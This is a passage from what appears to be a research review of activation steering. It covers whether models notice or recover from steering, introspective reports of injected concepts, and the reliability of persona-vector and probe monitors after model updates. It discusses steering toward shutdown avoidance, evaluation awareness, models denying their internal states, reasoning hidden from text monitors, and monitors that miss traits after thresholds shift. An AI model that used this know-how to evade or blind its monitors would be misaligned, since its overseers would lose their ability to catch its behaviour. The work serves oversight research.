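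Newer models aren't consistently easier to steer either. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B have the same number of parameters, but on the 512-concept test the older model scores 8.3 percentage points higher with yes-or-no labels, while the newer one scores 10.5 points higher with graded labels. With graded labels and three times the data, the gap shrinks to 1.6 points.

Post-training can also change how size affects a model's response to instructions. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) used short additions to the prompt, rather than vectors, to encourage or discourage behaviors such as avoiding shutdown. From the 4B to the 30B Qwen3 models, the gap between the two conditions grew from 67.6 to 78.9 percentage points in the instruction-tuned versions, but shrank from 42.4 to 34.7 points in the base versions and from 71.8 to 69.0 in the reasoning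 versions. With only 76 test scenarios, these changes could partly be chance, and responding to a prompt isn't the same as responding to a vector.

Researchers could test the effect of size more cleanly by extracting the same traits from the 7B and 32B versions of OLMo-3 at every stage of post-training, then comparing the best effect, the steering strength needed to reach it, and the usable range of strengths. If the larger model were easier to steer at every stage, size would be a more plausible cause than post-training. The two models come from separate training runs, though, so the result would still need to be repeated in another model family.

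## Can models notice steering and recover from it?

Models occasionally recover from steering while it is still being applied, but in the main study only one model did so with any regularity, in about 4% of its answers. Models can sometimes report that something has altered their activations. Training greatly improves their ability to report this, but doesn't make them harder to steer.

### Recovery in the middle of an answer

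Steering resistance is a model's recovery from steering while the steering is still active. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues measured it in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked five Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models 38 everyday questions, such as how to organize a closet, while steering every generated token toward an unrelated topic. They used one sparse autoencoder feature at a time. Features differ in how strongly they affect a model, so the researchers tuned the steering strength for each feature until first attempts at an answer averaged about 30 out of 100 for relevance.

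A judge model split each answer into attempts wherever the answer explicitly started over, for example with "let me try again", and scored each attempt. An answer counted as a recovery if the last attempt scored higher than the first. In one example, steering toward body positions made Llama 3.3 70B begin an explanation of probability with standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation, which raised its score from 0 to 75 despite a stray reference to a law of optics.

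Llama 3.3 70B restarted 7.4% of its answers and improved about half of those, for a recovery rate of 3.8%. The other four models restarted at most 1.2% of their answers and recovered in under 1%. Gemma 2 2B restarted five times in 4,948 answers. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. When the 70B model was steered with vectors made from random Wikipedia articles, its recovery rate was 3.6%, so the effect doesn't depend on autoencoder features, although that test covered only 278 answers.

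The recovery rate depends on carefully tuning the steering strength for each feature. When the researchers used one strength for all features, it peaked at 1.0%, because any single strength is too weak for some features and garbles the text for others.

### Does the model notice the steering or its own text?

A model might restart simply because the text it has already written is off topic. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic answers and had Llama 3.3 70B continue them without steering. It restarted 7.0% to 13.5% of the time, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. With steering on, the same questions led to restarts only 2% to 3% of the time, and about half of those improved the answer. This rate is below the 7.4% in the main test because the comparison needed long off-topic answers, which left out early restarts. Off-topic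 text alone can therefore trigger a restart, and steering seems to make restarts both rarer and less successful.

It is harder to explain how the model stays on topic afterwards. On-topic text helps a model stay on topic, so the researchers compared three kinds of steered text, taken from 447 episodes and scored for relevance.

| Steered text | Mean relevance |
|---|---|
| With no earlier on-topic text | 8.7 |
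| After on-topic text written without steering, as long as the model's own correction | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after it restarted | 54.5 |

About half of the improvement comes from having on-topic text to continue. The rest could come from an internal mechanism that counteracts the steering, or the model's own correction might be more helpful context than other on-topic text.

Selection may also explain part of the gap. The study counts a restart as a recovery only if it improved the answer, so the last row includes only texts with improved answers, while the texts in the middle row were not selected this way. Including failed restarts would make the comparison fairer.

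Comparing activations on questions paired with their own answers and with answers to other questions identified 26 features that might be involved in recovery. Setting all 26 to zero reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% and recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%. When random features with similar activity were removed instead, the recovery rate was 4.2%, so the reduction is specific to the chosen features.

But nearly three quarters of the recoveries remained, and only about half of the features were clearly more active on off-topic text. On 20 new questions, removing the features lowered the recovery rate from 5.0% to 3.8%, a difference of about three answers. The features contribute to recovery, but these results don't show that they form a circuit for detecting steering.

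### Restarting more often without correcting better

Instructing Llama 3.3 70B to get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised restarts from 7.4% to 31.7% and recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. About half of the restarts improved the answer with or without the instruction, so the model tried to correct itself more often but was no better at it.

Fine-tuning had a similar effect on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained it on invented answers in which a model wanders off topic, admits the mistake and starts again. With more of these examples in the training data, the model restarted more often under steering, but the share of successful restarts didn't rise. The model wasn't steered during training, so training it under steering might work better.

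All of these tests used irrelevant topics, and the researchers left out abstract features because models have trouble recognizing abstract steering as abnormal. When a model is steered toward a behavioral trait such as sycophancy, its answer stays on topic, so the text gives it less reason to start over. In the closest known case of recovery from a trait vector, gpt-oss-20b occasionally returns to safety policy while being steered toward evil.

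### Is recovery a matter of size?

The 70B model is the largest of the five, but the study doesn't show that its size explains its recoveries. The models come from two families with different training, and the researchers steered them at different depths.

| Model | Layer steered | Depth | Layers remaining (about) | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33 of 80 | 41% | 47 | 3.8% |
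| Gemma 2 27B | 22 of 46 | 48% | 24 | Under 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19 of 32 | 59% | 13 | Under 1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16 of 26 | 62% | 10 | Under 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26 of 42 | 62% | 16 | Under 1% |

The 70B model had about twice as many layers left to counteract the steering as any other model. The researchers chose to steer it at layer 33 after seeing that this produced clearer recoveries, even though the autoencoder came from layer 50. Hodgeson (2026) reports that steering at layer 50 gave far less coherent answers, in *Endogenous Steering Resistance*, an article from AE Studio, the company where several of the researchers work. Hodgeson calls the link between model size and recovery preliminary.

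The judge also counts only explicit restarts, so it misses cases where a smaller model drifts back to the question without saying so. The researchers tried a second judge to detect these silent recoveries, but it flagged recoveries where human raters found none, so they didn't use its numbers.

### Can models report an injected concept?

A more direct test of whether a model notices steering is to ask it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations, then added a vector for a word such as "dust" and asked whether they detected anything. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the word and correctly identified the concept.

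Claude Opus 4.1 detected injected vectors about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one, and the vectors didn't make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was no. In one failure, the model denied noticing anything, wrote the out-of-place word "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, and only then reported an injection. It could have inferred the injection from its own text, as Llama 3.3 70B may do when it restarts an answer.

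Yes-or-no questions are a less reliable test of whether small models notice steering. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found that injections made Llama 3.1 8B more inclined to say "yes" to any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The shift was the same for questions about injected thoughts (correlation 0.999). They therefore asked models which of several sentences contained the injection, so that a bias toward "yes" couldn't help.

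At the best layer and strength, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model chose the right sentence about 65% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter model about 88%, while the 1-billion-parameter model did no better than chance. The advantage of size nearly disappears when results are averaged over layers and strengths.

| Llama model | Average accuracy before training | Average accuracy after training |
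|---|---|---|
| 1B | 9.6% | 60.6% |
| 3B | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| 8B | 16.8% | 28.3% |

Guessing among the ten sentences would give 10%. After training on the task, the smallest model does best. The study didn't match relative strength across models, which could affect both columns.

### What does a correct report show?

A model that reports an injection may only be noticing that something is unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which they prompted the model to be obsessed with a concept without changing its activations directly. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported injections in these trials too. They still couldn't tell the two cases apart when given "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, likewise found that open models can detect an injection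 without reliably identifying the concept, often guessing common words such as "apple".

A model could still detect steering just by noticing that something is unusual. But when Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked eight open models whether something had altered their computation, none did better than chance, although their activations contained the information needed to answer.

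The test closest to steering a behavioral trait is in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026), which added a pain vector to Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Qwen 2.5 32B named pain in none of 2,880 steered trials in the main test, yet a linear probe could tell pain from sadness with at least 98% accuracy. Forced to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, the model deleted the photographs in at least 80% of trials when steered toward pain, compared with 16% to 29% when steered toward sadness. A trait vector can therefore be detectable by a probe and change a model's behavior without the model reporting it.

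The question's format probably explains much of the disagreement between these studies. Models do better when they only have to say where an injection occurred. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters picked the right one of ten token positions 44% to 66% of the time, even though "none" was also allowed. However, the researchers used only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials.

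The prompt also affects whether a model reports an injection. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied injections even though the logit lens showed signs of detection in its middle layers. Giving it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised reported detection from 0.3% to 39.9% and increased false alarms by only 0.6 percentage points.

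### Why does detection appear at preference training?

Base models generally can't tell whether an injection has occurred. Lindsey found no base model that reported injections more often when one was present than when none was. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the base version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in about 40% of trials with one and 42% of trials without.

The same study followed OLMo-3.1 32B through post-training and ran additional training to find out which part mattered. The table shows the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, in percentage points.

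| Model | Difference |
|---|---|
| Official SFT model | −11.5 |
| Official DPO model | +9.8 |
| SFT model after more SFT on preferred answers | −13.5 |
| SFT model after DPO on 5,000 pairs | +14.4 |
| SFT model after DPO with preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| Base model after DPO, with no SFT | +8.4 |

The model has to learn from the contrast between better and worse answers, since learning from preferred answers alone doesn't help. Training on this contrast worked with every type of preference data in the study. None of the preference training was about injections, so the ability is a side effect.

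Some of the change could come from the model becoming less likely to say "yes" overall. Suppose it says "yes" whenever an internal score exceeds a threshold. In ordinary trials the score is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an injection doubles the standard deviation without moving the mean. With a threshold of −1, the model says "yes" in 84% of ordinary trials and 69% of injected ones, a difference of −15 points. If training raises the threshold to 2, the rates fall to 2% and 16%, and the difference becomes +14 points, even though the model has learned nothing new about injections.

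The model's internals suggest that this explanation is incomplete. In the post-trained Gemma model, certain features push toward "no" by default and become less active when an injection moves the activations in either direction. This pattern is much weaker in the base model. Researchers disagree about which components matter most. Zou and colleagues suppressed reports by resetting 32 attention heads, while *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that removing whole attention layers made little difference. The models and tasks differed, so both findings could be right.

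Post-training also hides some of a model's ability to notice steering. Removing the refusal direction from Gemma 3 27B raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3%. Adding a trained vector raised detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts, with no false alarms. The model may have learned to deny having internal states, which seems to suppress correct reports too. A low detection rate in an ordinary chat model is therefore weak evidence that it can't notice steering.

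### Training models to notice steering

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to detect steering, and the models became much better at it. They injected concept vectors about two thirds of the way through each model and trained it to report them, then tested the models on 121 new concepts. They also tested whether steering could make five of the models give wrong answers to factual questions.

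| Model | Detection before | Detection after | Steered to wrong answer before | Steered to wrong answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 5.8% | 94.8% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | Not reported | Not reported |
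| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 33.0% | 45.6% |

None of the trained models reported an injection when there was none. The larger model learned better in both the Qwen and the Llama pair, the opposite of what Hahami and colleagues found with sentences. The two studies used different tasks, so it isn't clear whether size helps a model learn to detect steering.

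The trained models detect only vectors similar to those used in training. In Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate was at least 64% for vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or more to the training type, but only 1% for principal components, whose similarity was 0.29. Someone who knew how the model was trained could probably choose a vector that it wouldn't report.

All five models also became easier to steer toward wrong answers, partly because strong steering often made the original models incoherent, and incoherent answers don't count as wrong. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 32B's answers were incoherent, while the trained version stayed fluent and tended to give the wrong answer.

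Fine-tuning also weakened the model's safety training. Without steering, the fine-tuned Qwen 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1% before fine-tuning. The results therefore don't show that noticing steering makes a model more vulnerable. Comparing these models with ones fine-tuned for as long on an unrelated task would separate the effect of detection from that of fine-tuning. The results also don't suggest that models use what they notice to resist steering.

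### What would show that resistance grows?

To show that resistance grows with size, researchers would need to compare models of several sizes from one family, all with similar post-training. They should steer each model at several depths, including depths that leave every model the same number of layers for recovery. They should also have each model continue off-topic text without steering. If larger models also start over more often in that test, they may just be better at catching errors in text.

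A failure to steer isn't enough either. The shrinking usable range in *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, for example, isn't a recovery.

Testing recovery across the OLMo-3 post-training checkpoints could help distinguish between two explanations. If recovery depends on detecting the steering itself, it should first appear at DPO, where detection appears. If it depends on rereading the text, it should increase most when reinforcement learning teaches the model to check its reasoning and backtrack. Repeating the test with sycophancy vectors would show whether models can recover when the steered answer stays on topic.

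## Can trait directions monitor later and larger models?

A trait direction can often monitor a later version of the same model, but developers need to recheck it after every update and may have to reset its threshold or extract the direction again. A larger model needs a new direction. Monitoring adds nothing to the activations, so the model has no steering to notice or resist. But a monitor built on one model's activations can give wrong results on another's.

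### Persona vectors as monitors

Chen et al. (2025), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, introduced persona vectors partly as a monitoring tool. According to VentureBeat, the method needs only a short description of a trait. A program uses the description to generate test questions and opposing instructions, such as "You are an evil AI" and "You are a helpful AI". The persona vector comes from the contrast between the model's answers under the two instructions. The study covered traits such as malice, excessive agreeableness and making things up, and tested small open models, including Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

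Before a model wrote anything, Chen and colleagues projected its activations onto one of the vectors to predict its behavior. This can work only if the prompt or earlier conversation has already moved the model toward the trait. That is plausible, since the user's latest message also explained much of a model's next position on the Assistant Axis. To detect a trait that appears halfway through a long answer, a monitor would have to keep checking activations as the model writes.

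The vectors also track what fine-tuning does to a model. With v scaled to length 1, the movement along a persona vector is

shift = mean(h · v after fine-tuning) − mean(h · v before fine-tuning)

Chen and colleagues found that this kind of shift correlated strongly with changes in the trait itself, including unintended changes. The result suggests that a persona vector still represents the same trait after fine-tuning. But a correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the scores, so it can't show where to set a monitor's threshold.

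Developers can use the same vectors to screen data before training. A measure called projection difference estimates how far a dataset would push a model toward a trait, and Chen and colleagues found that it predicted the later change in behavior well. It also picked out some individual examples that didn't look harmful to people and that a language-model judge had missed.

### Steering during training to prevent a shift

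Chen and colleagues also prevented some unwanted shifts with a method they call preventative steering. They steer the model *toward* the unwanted trait during fine-tuning, then stop when training ends.

A simplified example shows why this can work. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that fine-tuning can act like adding a constant vector to the residual stream. Suppose a model would fit a flawed dataset best if its activations lay 4 units further along the evil vector. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights to produce those 4 units. If steering already supplies them, training should change the weights little in that direction, and the model stays near its starting point once the steering stops. If steering supplies only 3 units, the weights may learn the remaining one.

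The alternative is to let the shift happen and subtract the vector whenever the finished model runs. Chen and colleagues found that this worked but sometimes made the model worse at other tasks, while preventative steering preserved its general abilities better. Preventative steering requires knowing which trait to guard against. Training may also rotate the trait direction, in which case the original vector would no longer cancel the pressure exactly.

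Anthropic suggested in a blog post that it would use persona vectors to improve future versions of Claude. The experiments described here support their use in models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters, so their usefulness in a much larger model is an inference.

### A good direction with the wrong threshold

If fine-tuning adds a constant vector b to every activation, each score along v becomes

(h + b) · v = h · v + b · v

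Every score moves by the same amount, b · v, so the direction separates the trait exactly as well as before and the AUROC doesn't change. The monitor can still fail, because its threshold was right only for the old scores.

Suppose scores for ordinary answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while scores for answers showing the trait have mean 4 and the same spread. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of ordinary answers. The table shows what happens when an update shifts all the scores but the threshold stays the same.

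| Shift in every score | Ordinary answers flagged | Trait answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 95% |
| +1.5 | 20% | 99.9% |
| −1.5 | Under 0.01% | 57% |

With a million ordinary answers a day, the upward shift raises false alarms from 10,000 to about 200,000, which operators would notice quickly. The downward shift is more dangerous because the monitor then misses 43% of the answers it should catch, and operators could take the drop in alarms as a sign that the model is behaving well.

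Moving the threshold by the same amount as the scores shifted fixes both problems. A developer can find the new threshold by running the updated model on ordinary prompts and taking the score that 99% of the answers fall below. This takes a fairly large sample. Even with 1,000 answers, only about 10 will lie above the threshold, and that number varies by about 3 from sample to sample.

Resetting the threshold can also hide a real change. Chen and colleagues treat movement along a persona vector as a sign that the trait has grown stronger. If an update makes a model more sycophantic, its ordinary answers will score higher because they are more sycophantic, and a new threshold based on them would treat the extra sycophancy as normal. Someone therefore has to read a sample of the newly flagged answers before changing the threshold.

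To check the direction itself, developers need labeled examples of the trait from the updated model. The same examples can show whether another layer now works better. The best layer may also change in a new model of a different size, as it did for evaluation awareness in Qwen and Gemma. The old vector usually won't have the right number of coordinates, and even when it does, the coordinates of two separately trained models can't be expected to match. Developers therefore need to build a new monitor for a larger model, but they can reuse the extraction method and the labeled text.

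### How well do old probes survive fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning often does more than shift a probe's scores. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on post-trained versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B, then updated the models and tested the unchanged probes. Some updates only quantized the model, storing its weights less precisely to save memory. Others used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small addition to the weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model.

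| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes losing at least 0.05 | Probes ending below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1% to 3% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

A uniform shift can't lower the AUROC, so the probes that lost accuracy must have stopped fitting the model in some other way. The information was still in the updated models, since training a new probe typically recovered 98% of the loss in 42 cases. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a similar result for Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Even when a detector of harmful text had guided the fine-tuning, newly trained linear probes separated harmful from harmless text about as well as in the original model.

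The losses in Duan's tests depended heavily on what the probe was for. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for distinguishing unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. The personal information probes may have done worst partly because two of the seven fine-tuning conditions taught the models to remove personal information. But fine-tuning on refusal did little harm to the probe for unsafe requests, so training a behavior doesn't necessarily ruin the related monitor.

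These probes read the end of the prompt, but a monitor for sycophancy or malice would often have to read the answer. In a smaller check on 12 cases, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes that read answers and by 0.030 for probes that read prompts. Monitors for behavioral traits may therefore need repair more often than the main results suggest.

A small drop in AUROC can also come with a large drop in detection. For the high-stakes probes, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the share of positive examples caught at a 1% false alarm rate fell by 12 percentage points. Duan held the false alarm rate fixed in this comparison, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the old threshold would have produced.

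Duan's least demanding repair needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models, then finds a matrix A that maps the new activations, h, back onto the old ones. The original probe then takes A × h as input instead of h. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, with success defined as recovering at least half the lost AUROC or getting back above 0.70. The average results exceeded this lenient standard. Repaired probes for personal information reached an AUROC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

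The mapping could hide changes in a model's character. If an update made a model more sycophantic on every prompt, a mapping fitted to match the old activations could subtract that change along with the harmless drift. Duan's tests would not reveal this problem because their labels describe the prompts, which stay the same when the model changes. For traits of the model itself, it is safer to repair the monitor using labeled answers from the new version.

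Duan also trained a predictor to estimate which probes an update would damage. For kinds of update not in its training data, its rankings correlated with the actual damage at 0.72, compared with 0.58 for a simple table of past averages. On a model not in its training data, the advantage nearly disappeared (0.67 against 0.64). This isn't surprising, since the study included only two models, but it means developers can't yet rely on such predictions when they replace one model with another.

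Evidence from full post-training is also mixed. Truth directions from base models stay accurate in their post-trained versions, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that some early persona vectors still steer the finished model. Neither result shows whether a threshold set on the earlier model still works on the later one. LoRA also changes a model less than the training between two commercial releases does, so the losses between releases could be larger.

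### Activation monitors on large and deployed models

Developers already use activation monitors on some of the largest models, mainly to detect misuse by users. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash that recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind drew on their findings for the probes it put into Gemini products. A probe reuses activations the model has already computed, so it costs over 10,000 times less than having a language model check each request.

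Kramár and colleagues trained the probes below only on short prompts, then tested them on the same model with prompts of up to a million tokens.

| How the probe combines token scores | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Linear, highest running average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
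| Attention, highest average over 10 tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |

Averaging fails because a short harmful request barely changes the average score of a very long prompt. If 100 harmful tokens each score 10 and the other 900,000 score zero, the average is about 0.001. Taking the highest score avoids this but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, because any single token can trigger the monitor. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering it, a prompt of a million such tokens would cause a false alarm 63% of the time. The third probe learns which tokens to weigh most heavily within each short window, and is the only one of the three that handles both problems well.

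Persona vectors could have the same problem. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, which uses Chen and colleagues' method, averages activations over all the tokens of an answer. If an agent behaved badly for only one paragraph of a day's work, the average would barely change.

Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds with Google's probes, accepting requests that scored below the lower one and flagging those above the higher one. A language model judged the uncertain cases in between. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide. A modest shift in scores would first increase the number of uncertain cases, which would give operators some warning.

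In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic trained and tested a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4, using the activations of all layers together so that it didn't have to find the best layer. The probe shared fewer mistakes with separate language-model classifiers than those classifiers shared with one another, so combining the two methods improved the defense. The researchers suggest that a probe could serve as a first stage that takes little compute.

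The largest model in this group is Reflection AI's Beam, with 501 billion parameters. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network that processes Beam's activations at every token and retains information from earlier tokens. They set its threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless agent sessions in a validation set. On new sessions, it detected 93.1% of the harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model given the text.

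The same monitor's false-alarm rate also depends on what people use the model for. A stricter setting, meant to flag 1% of harmless sessions, flagged 0.09% of ordinary coding sessions but 2.0% of harmless questions about security. The rates differ 22-fold with no change to the model, though one counts whole sessions and the other single requests. Even a developer who never retrains a model would have to recalibrate its monitor when people start using the model differently.

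These studies show that activation monitors can work at the scale of current commercial models, but they provide less evidence about trait directions. Alfano and colleagues' monitor is nonlinear and learned from over a million labeled passages, while a persona vector is one direction taken from a much smaller set of answers. Also, whether a request is harmful is a property of the text, and such properties are generally easier to read in larger models than the model's own tendencies. None of the three studies reports what happened to an old monitor when a new model replaced the one it was built for. The claim that a frontier model's monitors also become less reliable after fine-tuning is a reasonable inference from small open models.

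### Internal signals in audits

Developers also read internal signals when they test a model before release. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes one such audit, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses it in detail. An investigator with tools for interpreting activations reviewed each test conversation, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more for evaluation awareness meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice.

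Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card doesn't report how the awareness changed the model's behavior, or by how much. The percentages are also comparable only if the tools are equally sensitive in all four models. If evaluation awareness were easier to read in Mythos 5.2, its percentage would be higher even if the model were no more aware. This is a serious possibility, because tests on open models found large differences in readability between sizes and families.

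Better internal monitors would be useful because other kinds of monitoring are getting weaker. On December 2, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* and a technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026). The monitors they describe are language models that review an agent's actions and written reasoning. In the technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties these monitors rely on are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

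Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads text can't see this reasoning, but the model still has to carry it out in its activations. A trait direction would reveal only a little of it. It might show that a model is leaning toward flattery or malice, but not what the model has worked out.

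AISI had already considered internal monitoring as a fallback in May. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) drew on interviews with 25 experts and concluded that methods for reading a model's internals are promising but not yet mature enough to make up for oversight lost elsewhere. They note that simple linear probes are starting to enter production, but more advanced techniques are still experimental. It is also unknown how well activation monitors would work against a model that deliberately tried to evade them.

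Developers could fill the main gap in this evidence without revealing how their monitors work. Whenever they release a new version of a model, they could run the old monitor on it with the old threshold and publish the detection and false-alarm rates. They could then publish the same figures after recalibrating the threshold and after retraining the probe. The differences would show whether the scores had shifted, the direction had changed, or the trait had become harder to read.

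## How much control does steering give before it does damage?

In models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, steering can shift a trait by about 12 percentage points on average, though less reliably in written answers than in multiple choice. It usually lowers scores on general tests by no more than a few points, but abilities those tests don't measure can suffer more. These side effects complicate the use of steering to see how large commercial models behave when they don't recognize that they are being tested.

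### Choosing a strength within a limit

Raj used contrastive activation addition to steer seven behaviors in four post-trained models: Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. The behaviors were sycophancy, refusal, hallucination (making up facts), corrigibility, survival instinct (favoring the model's own continued operation), a preference for immediate rewards, and coordination with other AI systems. Each question offers two answers, one of which shows the behavior. The gain is how much steering changes that answer's probability in the intended direction.

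Raj first chose the layer, based only on behavior. Raj quickly scanned every layer to find the most promising region, then tried nine strengths from −2 to +2 at nine neighboring layers and kept the layer with the largest combined gain from adding and subtracting the vector. At a strength of 1, the added vector is as long as the average of the seven behavior vectors at that layer.

The choice of strength also took ability into account. Raj measured accuracy on three benchmarks: MMLU (academic knowledge), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (common sense). A strength was acceptable only if every benchmark met this condition:

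lower 95% confidence bound on the change in accuracy ≥ −limit

The limit was 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj chose the acceptable strength with the largest gain, or zero if no other strength qualified. Raj then kept the layer and strength fixed and tested them on new questions about behavior and ability.

Across 109 different nonzero settings, the gains carried over almost perfectly to new data, averaging 12.4 points compared with 12.5 on the data used to choose the settings. The rank correlation between the two sets of gains was 0.945. Staying within the ability limit was harder. The table covers 56 cases, one for each combination of model, behavior and steering direction.

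| Allowed loss | Nonzero settings | Gain held up | Ability held up | Both held up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 23 | 9 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 48 | 44 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | Not reported | Not reported | 43 (76.8%) |

The percentages exclude cases where the best choice was not to steer. Across all 56 cases, the share with a setting that held up rises from 16% at 1 point to 71% at 3 points and 77% at 5 points.

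The 1-point limit is so strict partly for statistical reasons. Suppose steering turns 2.5% of MMLU answers from right to wrong and another 2.5% from wrong to right. Accuracy doesn't change, but with 1,500 questions the lower bound is

−1.96 × √(0.05 / 1,500) = −0.011

This is a loss of 1.1 points, so a harmless vector would fail. Raj also warns that the low survival rate at this limit may reflect cautious bounds rather than real damage.

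The gains depend on the learned directions. Random directions had almost no effect on the behaviors, either at the same length or when Raj scaled them to disturb unrelated answers as much as the learned directions did.

The average gain was 16.8 points in Llama 2 and 16.3 in Mistral, but only 8.8 in Llama 3.1 and 8.1 in Qwen2.5. The two Llama models are almost the same size, so size can't explain why the newer one gained about half as much. The difference could come from training, from different baselines, or from the different mix of settings in each average.

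### Damage outside the protected tests

Raj also tested the settings from the 3-point limit on two abilities that played no part in choosing the steering strength. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by an average of 6.63% on Wikipedia articles. Accuracy on GSM8K, a grade-school math test, fell by an average of 10.24 percentage points, more than three times the loss Raj allowed on the protected tests. Raj tested each setting on only 64 math problems, and just 14 of the 56 settings showed a clear drop on their own, so the average is more informative than any single result.

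Steering may hurt math performance more because the model has to write out a solution. An MMLU or ARC answer depends on a single prediction, while a math solution can take a hundred steered tokens or more, any of which could introduce an error. Reasoning models write far more tokens, so a steering strength that looks safe on multiple-choice questions could be too high for them.

The damage grew with the relative strength of the steering, with a rank correlation of 0.82 for text prediction and 0.57 for math. Using the weakest steering that achieves the desired change should therefore limit the damage.

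Steering one behavior can also shift another. Raj tested all 42 ordered pairs of behaviors at seven depths, adding a steering vector one fifth as long as the typical residual stream vector. The average side effect was about 3.6 percentage points 42% of the way through the network and 0.6 to 1.6 points at the other depths. In three of the four models, the best layers for steering are around that depth, so steering at a layer with smaller side effects may also reduce control.

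The angle between two behavior vectors predicted these side effects poorly. Its correlation with the signed effect was 0.29, and the correlation between their magnitudes was only 0.04. Developers therefore have to measure side effects directly.

Steering is sometimes meant to reduce a model's abilities. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a 2026 article from deeplearning.ai, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 originally listed steering vectors among the methods for making the model less effective at building highly capable AI. The safeguard worked without notifying users, and Anthropic has since changed it.

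### From multiple choice to written answers

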